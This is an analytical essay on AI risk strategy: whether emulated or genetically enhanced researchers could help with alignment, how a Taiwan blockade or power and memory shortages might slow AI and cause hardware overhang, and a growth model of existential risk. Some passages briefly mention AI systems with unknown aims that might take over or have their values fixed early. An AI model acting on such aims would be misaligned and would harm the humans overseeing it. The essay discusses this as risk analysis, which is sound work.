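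Some of the other dangers would shrink too. AI systems can be copied, tested for loyalty and deleted, so a government that wanted an obedient police force wouldn't need to wait for emulations. But people might still want emulations of themselves to outlive their bodies, and those copies could be stolen, tortured or denied legal rights even if they never worked.

Protecting workers doesn't require knowing which technology will come first. In 1994, Hanson told his readers to own a mix of assets so they could cope with a large drop in wages, and added in a footnote that they should do the same in case AI arrived before uploads.

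## Enhanced or emulated human minds as a way to make AI safer

Some researchers would welcome brain emulation despite its dangers, because they expect emulated people to be better than today's humans at making AI safe. Others hope to raise human intelligence biologically for the same purpose. Both groups doubt that current researchers can succeed on the first attempt at alignment, which means building an AI system that has the aims its makers intended. Both proposals would take a long time, and advanced AI could easily arrive first.

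### Choosing and editing embryos

Embryo selection relies on genetic differences between siblings. A couple using IVF produces several embryos, and a laboratory reads the DNA of each. A statistical model adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict which child would score highest on an intelligence test, and the clinic implants that embryo.

The expected gain from picking the best of *n* embryos is

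*z* × *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predictions among one couple's embryos, and *z* is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws usually lies above the average. For ten embryos *z* is 1.54. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a very good predictor, with an *s* of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos gives only about 18.8, because *z* rises slowly. Karavani and colleagues (2019) simulated the choice using the predictors available at the time and got about 2.5 points. All of these are predictions, and nobody has yet checked them against selected children who have grown up.

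None of these gains would reliably produce another Einstein. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of seven standard deviations above the mean, or 105 IQ points, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. To get close to that, a laboratory would have to repeatedly turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select among the new embryos. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds might add up to 65 points. Gene editing would change the variants directly, but each has such a small effect that a large gain would probably take hundreds of accurate edits. The predictors also come from data on ordinary people, so they may fail far outside the normal range.

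A researcher born from an embryo selected in 2027 would be 25 in about 2052. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies where AI is heading, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even if that succeeded, the child would be only about twelve when the delay ended.

The stronger methods would take longer, because nobody can yet make working human eggs or sperm from stem cells. The blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification, guessed in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* that $200 million to $1 billion might make these methods technically possible within five to ten years. If that effort began in 2027, the first children would turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. A commenter expected the whole process to take about fifty years, because doctors would want to see one cautiously modified generation reach adulthood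 before going further.

### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, but nobody has a method likely to produce a large gain. A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read or stimulate neurons, and might one day give a person extra memory or a faster link to software. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of epilepsy patients in patterns based on each patient's brain activity, which improved their scores on memory tests by about a third. This was a real gain, but on a narrow task and in people who often have memory problems. No one has shown that an implant raises general intelligence.

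In *FAQ*, a 2026 essay on whether AGI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, tsvibt argues that methods for enhancing adults could also take decades. Genetic studies can use data from the many people already alive, but each experiment on an adult brain yields one result after months or years. Researchers can test safety in animals but can't learn much about human-like intelligence from them. Each tenfold increase in the number of brain electrodes might take several years, and a large gain might need several such increases. Gene-editing tools would have to get past the skull and the blood–brain barrier, and an adult brain has already lost much of its early flexibility.

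A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might go faster, and tsvibt would consider joining one. But the essay openly argues only one side, and its pessimism about enhancing adults helps the case for its author's own field. Adult methods deserve some exploratory funding because even a modest success could arrive decades before the first enhanced children finish their training.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal

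Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence and use the time to create smarter researchers. They explain the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the difficulty of knowing whether an idea works. Alchemists were sure they were close to turning lead into gold, and they could be wrong for centuries without disaster, but the first mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't.

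AI companies would rather have AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answers. They trust enhanced humans more because they come "pre-aligned", with the same basic emotions and social motives as other people.

But ordinary people couldn't easily check an enhanced researcher's answers either. They would have to trust the researcher's motives and rely on other enhanced people to find mistakes. That is still better than relying on an AI system with unknown aims, provided the researchers don't seize power themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this danger, and suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. That advice suits adults, but nobody can tell whether an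 embryo will grow up to be altruistic or to want to work on AI.

It is also unclear whether more intelligence would bring the self-knowledge that the plan requires. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none work on the danger from AI. Most of them may have other interests or disagree about the danger. Still, good judgement about what to work on seems to depend on more than the abilities IQ tests measure, which are the ones embryo selection could target.

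The plan depends on the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the plan would not solve the problem if a breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032, and that even enhanced researchers would need years or decades without a race. If the first strongly enhanced cohort turned 25 in 2057 and needed another ten years, the halt would have to last until about 2067. Governments have kept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in force for longer than such a halt would need to last, but a uranium plant is much easier to detect than a new algorithm.

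### Smarter people could also build AI faster

The main objection is that many of the enhanced people would work on making AI more capable. Bostrom accepted this in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). He expected enhancement to bring machine intelligence sooner, but thought it "on balance beneficial" for more competent people to oversee the change.

Whether he was right depends on which work enhancement speeds up most. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15, which is still too late. Alignment research would have to speed up at least one and a half times as much as AI development for the solution to arrive in time.

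*HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons why enhancement might do harm, suggests that enhancement would help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. People who make AI more capable can run many experiments at once, quickly see what works, and combine improvements. Alignment researchers get less feedback, because the worst problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Each idea in alignment also tends to depend on understanding earlier ones. Regulation would benefit even less, because officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate, and most of them would not be enhanced.

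In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), tsvibt defends enhancing human intelligence with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. The companion essay makes the good counterargument that today's level has an advantage, because laws, schools and professional norms have adapted to it and might fail to restrain a sudden group of much cleverer people. The reversal test therefore supports a slow, widespread rise in intelligence better than it supports creating a small group of geniuses.

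A more convincing argument in part 1 is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do, because a developer can build a dangerous system by trial and error but has to understand a safe one before switching it on. Abundance could also help, because companies would find it harder to justify gambling on superintelligence if human scientists were already curing diseases quickly.

A halt would remove much of the objection, because the companies running huge training experiments would have to stop while alignment research continued. But regulators can find a giant data centre much more easily than they can find a few people with ordinary computers and a new theory of learning. Enhanced people might be especially good at such theoretical work. So the researchers the halt is meant to produce could make it harder to maintain, and the danger would grow as more of them reached adulthood.

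### Why emulation might be safer

An emulated researcher could start work as soon as someone switched it on. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighed the possible benefits of developing emulations before other forms of advanced AI. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 27* lists three of these benefits.

- An emulation might inherit human motives, including compassion. However, a version good enough for office work could be too crude to preserve them, and human motives are often bad.
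- People know roughly how well a human mind performs, and running an emulation at twice the speed gives the same mind twice as much time. They know much less about how it would behave after someone modified it.
- Progress from human-level emulations to something far more capable might be slower, which would leave more time to react. It would also give several rival powers time to develop, and Bostrom thought that was probably bad.

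Daniel Eth adds some practical advantages of emulation in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial traits in people, and brains tolerate small errors. The first emulation would also join billions of existing human-level minds, none of which has taken over the world.

The risk is that research on emulation will first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular person. Bostrom expected this kind of spillover. A programmer might learn how the brain stores memories and build a powerful system around that discovery without reproducing whatever makes people kind. Eth describes a J-shaped curve in which AI first becomes less safe as it becomes more like a brain, because its design is messier, and then becomes safer once it is close enough to a brain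 to include human values.

Anna Salamon, who developed her argument with Shulman, said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that she was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the likely bottleneck and that funders could put more money into it, but developers of neuromorphic AI would also look there for ideas.

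### The second transition

Emulation wouldn't remove the need to deal with AI. Brains have limits that purpose-built software doesn't, so someone would probably still build superintelligent AI later, perhaps with the help of emulated programmers. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear because a second transition, to AI, would follow.

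As a hypothetical example, suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, suppose that its arrival carries a 10% risk and that AI, developed later with the help of emulations, carries a 12% risk. The probability that humanity survives both transitions is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, so the total risk is 20.8%. This is slightly higher than the risk of going straight to AI, even though each step is safer on its own.

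If *d* is the risk of going directly to AI, *e* the risk from the emulation transition and *a* the risk from the later AI transition, emulation first is safer when

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a* < *d*,

which means that *a* must be below (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from the emulation transition | Emulation first is safer if the later AI risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 18.4% |
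| 20% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% |

In the original example, the two orders are equally risky if the later AI risk falls from 12% to 11.1%, or if the emulation risk falls from 10% to 9.1%. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. The last row shows why pessimists about AI tend to like emulation more. If going straight to AI carries a 50% risk, emulations have to cut that risk by only about a ninth to offset their own 10% risk, compared with nearly half if going straight to AI carries a 20% risk.

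The comparison also assumes that emulation is harmless if it comes after AI, because a well-behaved superintelligence would manage it. If emulation still carried a 1% risk then, the AI-first total would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.99, which is also 20.8%.

So the choice depends mostly on how much emulations would reduce the later risk. Eth thinks they would reduce it a lot. People would probably choose unusually intelligent and ethical candidates for the first emulations, and fast copies could give an AI system far more feedback about human values than ordinary people could. Salamon calculated that a country four years ahead in an arms race would gain four thousand years of thinking time if its emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans.

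That figure overstates how useful the lead would be. An experiment that needs three months of computing would still take three months, which would feel like 250 years to the emulation waiting for the result. Early emulations probably wouldn't run that fast either. One human brain model might need 4,500 to 9,000 chips, by the earlier estimate, so a thousandfold speed-up could take millions of chips per person, if adding chips increased the speed at all. The extra time would help most with theory and with checking other people's arguments, and alignment may need a lot of both.

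Competition could also undo the careful choice of candidates. In the economy that Hanson describes, employers copy whoever is most profitable, and Eth admits that this pressure could overwhelm the preference for ethical people. He also quotes Hanson's reasons for expecting emulations to be more careful and better at coordinating, but a tight race could still lead their employers to neglect safety. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which most participants expected emulation to allow a safer route to AGI. The poll is weak evidence that they were right, because the participants had chosen to attend such a workshop.

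Even if it would be safer to develop emulation first, trying to bring that about might increase the risk. Suppose that developing emulation first lowers the total risk from 20% to 14.5%, and that neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk. A research programme would then lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points if it replaced ordinary AI with emulation, but raise it by 10 if it produced neuromorphic AI instead. The programme is worthwhile only if the first outcome is at least 1.8 times as likely as the second, and nobody has good evidence that it is. It therefore seems sensible that 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* supports research on how to govern the technology but is unsure whether speeding it up would be good.

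### How the timing of AI changes the value of both plans

The table shows how quickly the value of a slow plan falls as AI gets closer. It assumes a constant yearly chance of advanced AI from 2027. The last column extends a calculation in *FAQ* of how much existential risk is avoided if enhanced people end the danger from AI after 40 years instead of 50.

| Yearly chance of advanced AI | Median wait | Chance that none has arrived by 2052 | Risk removed by finishing ten years earlier |
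|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 60% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.4% | 0.01 points |

*FAQ* uses the 5% and 10% rows to argue that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AI will probably come soon. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a lot of money. But the figures in the last column hold only if AGI arriving before the deadline would always end humanity and the enhanced people would always succeed. If AI carries a 20% extinction risk and enhancement has a 20% chance of eliminating it, the 5.2 points become about 0.2 and the 1.0 becomes 0.04.

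Assuming a constant yearly chance of advanced AI arriving is also too simple. Someone might think AI is very likely within ten years but could take another fifty if current methods fail. The table would understate the value of enhancement for that person, because a slow plan matters only if AI is late. *FAQ* argues that late AI is more likely than most people think, since today's systems may have acquired most of their skills by imitating human work. That is a reason to keep some money in slow plans, but they don't replace preparing for AI within the next decade.

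A long halt to AI development would help enhancement more than emulation, because enhancement research could continue without much computing. A strict limit on large data centres might also stop anyone from running emulations. Without a halt, neither is likely to be ready in time on current forecasts, and emulation may be the less likely of the two, since researchers can't yet emulate a worm.

### What is still worth doing if AI comes first

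Some of this research would be useful even if enhanced people never help with alignment. Stem cell research could lead to infertility treatments, better genetic prediction could help parents avoid having children with serious diseases, and brain maps could help neurologists. These medical benefits are a better reason to fund the work than a small chance that it will succeed before advanced AI arrives. Funders of brain mapping should still ask whether particular results would mainly help people build neuromorphic systems.

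Improving institutions is a faster way to get better thinking than genetic engineering, because it doesn't require waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Bostrom suggested changing institutions to improve collective intelligence and wisdom, alongside genetic engineering. For example, a funder could pay independent teams to look for errors in a proposed safety method and publish how often they were right. This would address the overconfidence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, though it wouldn't give anyone new abilities.

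Rules for emulation would also be useful after advanced AI arrives, because it could make emulation possible much sooner than neuroscientists expect. Governments would need to decide who may copy a person, how to protect the copies from theft and whether anyone may delete them. A few lawyers and philosophers could draft those rules now without speeding up the technology.

AI might also make these plans practical. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI system could create emulations, which would then design the more powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI limited to biotechnology could speed up human enhancement. Either plan would require developers to stop at a system capable enough to do the biology but not to take over, and then hold back for years while the emulated or enhanced researchers worked. Before relying on either plan, developers would need a reliable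 test for when to stop and an agreement that prevented competitors from continuing.

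## Shocks that slow AI development

A war, a shortage or an industrial collapse could slow AI development without anyone deciding to slow it. AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power, so algorithms may keep improving during a shock that cuts off the supply of chips. People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome such a shock, but its effect on AI risk then depends heavily on how that supply recovers.

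### Dependence on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips run from about 60% to more than 90%, probably because people define "advanced" differently. Insurance Journal (2026) gives 62% for the most advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports 68% of capacity for a broad category that includes ten-year-old processes, and 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light. Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026) says that TSMC alone makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. The highest figure is probably the most relevant to AI, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have no manufacturer other than TSMC able to make their advanced chips in the quantities they need, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI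 investment boom*.

TSMC's share of world revenue from contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). New factories should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the United States would still make only about 10% of the world's chips. American-made chips also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of production, so the new factories would be much less useful during a blockade.

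### A war or blockade

When the LessWrong essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. The essay considers 22% a bit high. The Straits Times quotes an American intelligence assessment that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade in 2027. Still, even half the market's probabilities would be too high for AI forecasters to ignore, and the market's figures probably exclude blockades.

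A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and has an emergency reserve of only 11 days of liquefied natural gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week*. The government could ration electricity and supply the chip factories first, but that would only delay a shutdown.

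Nobody knows how long the loss would last. The LessWrong essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Its author calls the analysis mostly speculation. AI companies could also run short of money. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity, that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, and that a full-scale conflict could cost $10 trillion. AI companies that had lost customers and investors might be unable to buy many chips when production resumed.

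It is also unclear which country would gain an advantage. The United States would lose its main chip supplier but keep TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel could make. China also relies on Taiwan for much of its computing, and would probably lose access to American chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei from having their advanced chips made abroad. If China learned to manage without TSMC before a war, the war would narrow the American lead. The United States might also give China access to TSMC's technology as part of a peace deal, especially if American leaders didn't yet think advanced AI was important.

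### Shortages of power and memory

The war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in early 2026 tested how well AI development withstands a smaller shock. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted 20% of the world's LNG supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Taiwan had secured fuel until mid-May, although the article's headline said the island's chip industry was days from being crippled. Epoch AI expected even a long war to have little effect on AI unless it escalated dramatically. The industry seems to have coped, as Nvidia said in May that it planned to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, according to The Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event*.

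AI developers have some protection in a shortage because suppliers favour their most profitable customers. Memory makers already sell almost exclusively to AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, and the price of ordinary computer memory has soared. So far, people buying PCs have borne much of the cost. But because other buyers now get so little of the supply, AI companies could take little more from them if memory production fell.

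CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive saying that the bottleneck for AI was his company's supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Power was therefore not the tightest limit in 2026. During a power shortage, finished chips pile up, and developers can switch them on as soon as electricity arrives. A memory shortage can leave processors waiting in the same way. If chip factories are destroyed, no stockpile of chips builds up, and computing returns only as fast as companies can rebuild.

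### A two-year halt

Suppose that each year, the computing used to train the best models normally grows fivefold and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful. These round numbers are realistic. Forethought puts growth in training computing at about 4.5 times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times. Multiplying the two factors gives the growth in "effective computing". In the table, a shock stops growth in training computing for two years, while algorithms keep improving at their usual rate.

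| Time | Computing on trend | Computing in the halt | Gain from algorithms | Effective computing on trend | Effective computing in the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Two years | 25 | 1 | 9 | 225 | 9 |

By the end of the shock, computing power for training is 1/25 of its trend level, but algorithms have improved ninefold. If supply then returned to trend immediately, effective computing power would jump from 9 to 225 times its level before the shock, an increase that normally takes about 14 months, at fifteenfold a year. Developers could soon be running systems far more capable than any they had studied.

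The jump depends on how fast computing recovers. If it only resumed growing fivefold a year, it would stay 25 times below trend and there would be no jump. If it grew tenfold a year, it would return to trend in four to five years.

Threefold algorithmic progress is probably too optimistic for a halt, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model the rate of improvement as proportional to

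*A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*,

where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the computing available for experiments, *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. If growth in computing halves for long enough, growth in AI's abilities halves too. With *β* set at 1 for illustration, a fixed stock of chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Algorithms that had been improving threefold a year would then gain a factor of only 3.2 over the two-year halt, instead of 9.

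Whitfill and colleagues also used the model to study a milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending projections. The slowdown moved the date when AI could complete, with 50% reliability, software tasks that take people a month from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. The model assumes that computing power, not labour, limits research, so the delay would be shorter if AI systems could do enough of the research to make up for missing chips. The supporting evidence comes from only two families of models.

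*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that algorithmic improvements that work at any scale would continue under hardware limits, while others help only with a lot of computing. Epoch AI's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. But DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale, according to Epoch AI. Some of the algorithmic progress made during a halt in chip supply might therefore stay hidden until chips returned, which would make the jump in AI capabilities larger.

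A small shock has already slowed one kind of AI progress without stopping models from improving. By 2025, AI companies lacked the chips for much larger runs of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Meanwhile, according to Transformer, researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance.

### Whether progress catches up

The usual worry about hardware overhang is that chips will keep improving during a government ban on AI development, and developers will use all the new hardware as soon as the ban ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs but found no good example of a pause with an outside cause followed by catch-up growth driven by better inputs.

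Land speed records came closest to returning to their old trend after an outside shock, but didn't quite reach it. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving aircraft engines, and in 1963 a jet-powered car began two years of rapid record-breaking. Fibre-optic cables did catch up after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three changes at once.

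AI Impacts suggests that catch-up is rare because temporary bans tend to become permanent, investors and talented people move elsewhere, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a big customer. Only some of this applies to a war or shortage. Governments would be desperate to restore chip production, and investors might return quickly if they still expected AI to be profitable. But a war that destroyed factories would also slow hardware progress, so there would be less to catch up with. The rarity of catch-up in the historical search is therefore fairly reassuring if factories are destroyed, but less so if chips are only idle for lack of electricity.

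AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that AI progress makes further progress easier. Better models bring in revenue and help with research, and developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A company that skipped two generations of models would probably waste some of its new computing power.

### When the delay helps

A halt helps most when the recovery is slow. In the two-year example, a complete catch-up would put AI back on its original schedule. Safety researchers would have more time with weak systems and less with strong ones, but no extra time overall. That looks like a bad trade, because researchers learn more about dangerous AI from models that are close to being dangerous. If computing never caught up, the halt would leave AI about 14 months behind, and the later stages would pass at their normal speed.

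A slowdown in AI development helps only if people use the extra time. Researchers could go on studying existing models, and legislators could finish rules they had already started. But safety teams need chips too, and a company short of chips and revenue might keep serving its paying customers and cut its safety budget. No one has measured how AI companies divide their computing in a severe shortage, so this is a guess based on their incentives.

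The cause of a delay matters as much as its length. A war over Taiwan would probably end AI dialogue between the United States and China and add to the pressure to race, while a power shortage needn't make them trust each other less. Attacks on chip factories and data centres could lengthen the delay but would leave little room for safety research. A two-year delay could therefore plausibly lower AI risk if it came from a power shortage, but looks more likely to raise it if it came from a war.

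### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

*Superintelligence 27* summarises why Bostrom thought faster hardware would make AI more dangerous, which would be a reason to expect slower hardware to make it safer. Faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. A larger hardware overhang would make the change more sudden, so people would have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI system could reach. Cheap computing would also help small projects compete, and he expected them to be less careful. He thought a sudden change might have one benefit, since it could leave a single power in control and so avoid a struggle between several.

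Only some of these reasons favour a chip shortage. Scarce hardware forces developers to understand more, but the algorithms they invent during a shortage would let later projects do more with fewer chips, which could help the small projects Bostrom worried about.

Kenzi Amodei's objection that present dangers are underrated also applies here, because slower hardware prolongs the world's exposure to them. At Ord's rate of about 0.09% a year, though, a 14-month delay adds only about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, slower hardware would need to cut AI risk by only about one percentage point to offset the added risk. But these figures assume that the background risk stays constant, and a war that caused the delay would raise it.

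People alive today have another reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might save them from dying of old age. According to the post, this reason weakens as medicine improves, because someone with a decent chance of a very long life has more to lose from a catastrophe and so more reason to be careful.

### After an industrial collapse

A nuclear war or pandemic bad enough to destroy much of industry could delay AI by decades or longer. Chipmaking would be among the last industries to return, because it depends on so many others. One published guess is that the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95%, even if only one person in a thousand survived. Sceptics reply that a small population might not grow back, given how far birth rates have fallen in modern societies.

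There is almost no evidence to settle whether industrial civilisation would recover from a worldwide collapse, because one has never happened. Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly after 1945, but they could trade with countries that still had working factories. Europe recovered from the Black Death without having to restore power grids or chip factories.

If the collapse came before advanced AI, humanity would still face the arrival of AI once, under different conditions. If it came afterwards and destroyed the AI systems too, the survivors would eventually have to go through it again. That adds

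(1 − *p*₁) × *q* × *p*₂

to the total risk, where *p*₁ is the risk of existential catastrophe on the first attempt, *q* is the chance of a later collapse, and *p*₂ is the risk on the second attempt. If all three are 10%, the collapse adds 0.9 percentage points. If the second attempt is twice as dangerous, it adds 1.8.

The second attempt could be much safer than the first. Part of the 10% risk on the first attempt may reflect ignorance about whether a safety method works at all, and a method that worked once should work again if the survivors still have it. But they might have lost it, since unpowered solid-state drives can start losing data within a few years and the few people with practical experience of making AI safe would probably be dead. Survivors would have strong economic reasons to recover old technical knowledge, but that would include the methods for building powerful AI. Those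 methods may be easier to recover, because the main algorithms might fit in a short book, whereas much of the skill of making AI safe has never been written down.

It is even less clear whether the survivors would cooperate better. They might remember the disaster and build more cautious institutions, or they might blame each other and race to rearm. Researchers also disagree about whether democracy would return.

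## Whether faster technological progress lowers total risk

Slowing AI also keeps the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Some economists and technology writers conclude that faster progress is the safest way out of a dangerous period. The economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner make the most careful case for this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that speeding up all technology usually lowers the chance that humans ever cause an existential catastrophe, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

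### Passing quickly through dangerous levels

In the simplest version of their model, the yearly hazard depends only on which technologies exist. A given level of technology includes dangerous tools, such as ways to alter a virus, and protective ones, such as vaccines. The hazard reflects the balance between them. If *h*(*A*) is the hazard at technology level *A*, the total hazard over the whole future is

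*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) / speed(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*). In words, multiply the hazard at each level by the years spent there, then add up the results. Moving twice as fast halves the years at every level, so it halves *X*.

Suppose the world has to pass through two risky levels before it reaches a safe one. The yearly hazard is 0.1% at the first and 0.3% at the second (invented figures), and each normally lasts 50 years. *X*, the yearly hazard added up over both levels, is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, which means an 18% chance of catastrophe. At double speed each level lasts 25 years, *X* is 0.10, and the chance falls to 9.5%. But the speed-up nearly doubles the risk in the first 50 years, from 4.9% to 9.5%, because the world reaches the second level sooner. Someone who looked only at that period would think the speed-up was a mistake.

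The benefit of faster progress depends on reaching a safe level at the end. If the hazard stayed at 0.3% forever, a catastrophe would happen eventually at any speed, and faster progress would only shorten the expected wait from about 366 years to about 350. Stopping at the first level wouldn't prevent a catastrophe either, since the world would still face a 0.1% risk every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to survive the nuclear standoffs again.

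### Why richer societies might become safer

So far, nothing in the model explains why the hazard should ever fall. In the fuller version, it falls because people pay for safety. A society can consume everything its technology allows, or it can give up some consumption, for example by banning a risky process or funding pandemic detection. If *x* is the share it consumes, the hazard is

*h* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

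where *k* is a constant, *α* measures how quickly technology adds danger, and *β* measures how well sacrifice reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets *α* at 1 and *β* at 2. If technology doubles and society still consumes everything, the hazard doubles. If society keeps its consumption at the old level instead, *x* halves and the hazard falls to 2 × (1/2)² = half of what it was.

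A poor society values extra consumption too much to make that sacrifice. As it gets richer, another dollar matters less and survival matters more, so at some point it starts paying for safety and the hazard begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern economists have proposed in which pollution rises with early industry and falls once people can afford to clean up.

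In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption grows. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number called *γ*. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, while at *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The model requires *γ* to be above 1, and many economists think it is.

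In the simulation, the risk that humanity destroys itself is 0.1% a year today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. A ten-year leap forward would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it would remove only the risk from the ten years skipped. If the leap also added a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, perhaps by leaving less time to test a superintelligence, it would do more harm than good.

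The simulation also assumes that governments choose the level of safety spending that is best for people with ordinary impatience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley think actual policy is far from that level. Wealth buys some kinds of safety much better than others. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years, since crashes are obvious and airlines pay for them. Markets do much worse when harm appears slowly or falls on outsiders, as it did with asbestos and air pollution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the safety response may never come if people fail to coordinate, or if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger.

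### What cancels or reverses the benefit

Faster progress may not lower total risk if the hazard depends on something other than the level of technology. The table shows the case with two risky levels under different assumptions.

| Source of the hazard | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| The level of technology | 18% | 9.5% |
| Each new discovery, at a fixed risk | 18% | 18% |
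| Each new discovery, at twice the risk if made twice as fast | 18% | 33% |
| The level of technology, until safety work ends in year 100 | 18% | 22% |

The second row describes a series of transition risks. The economist Charles Jones compared this to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds but stopping does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover such cases by making the hazard proportional to speed^*ζ*. The total risk built up at each level is then proportional to speed^(*ζ* − 1), and the first three rows correspond to a *ζ* of 0, 1 and 2. A race to build advanced AI looks more like the third row than the second, because hurried developers test less, but nobody has measured *ζ*.

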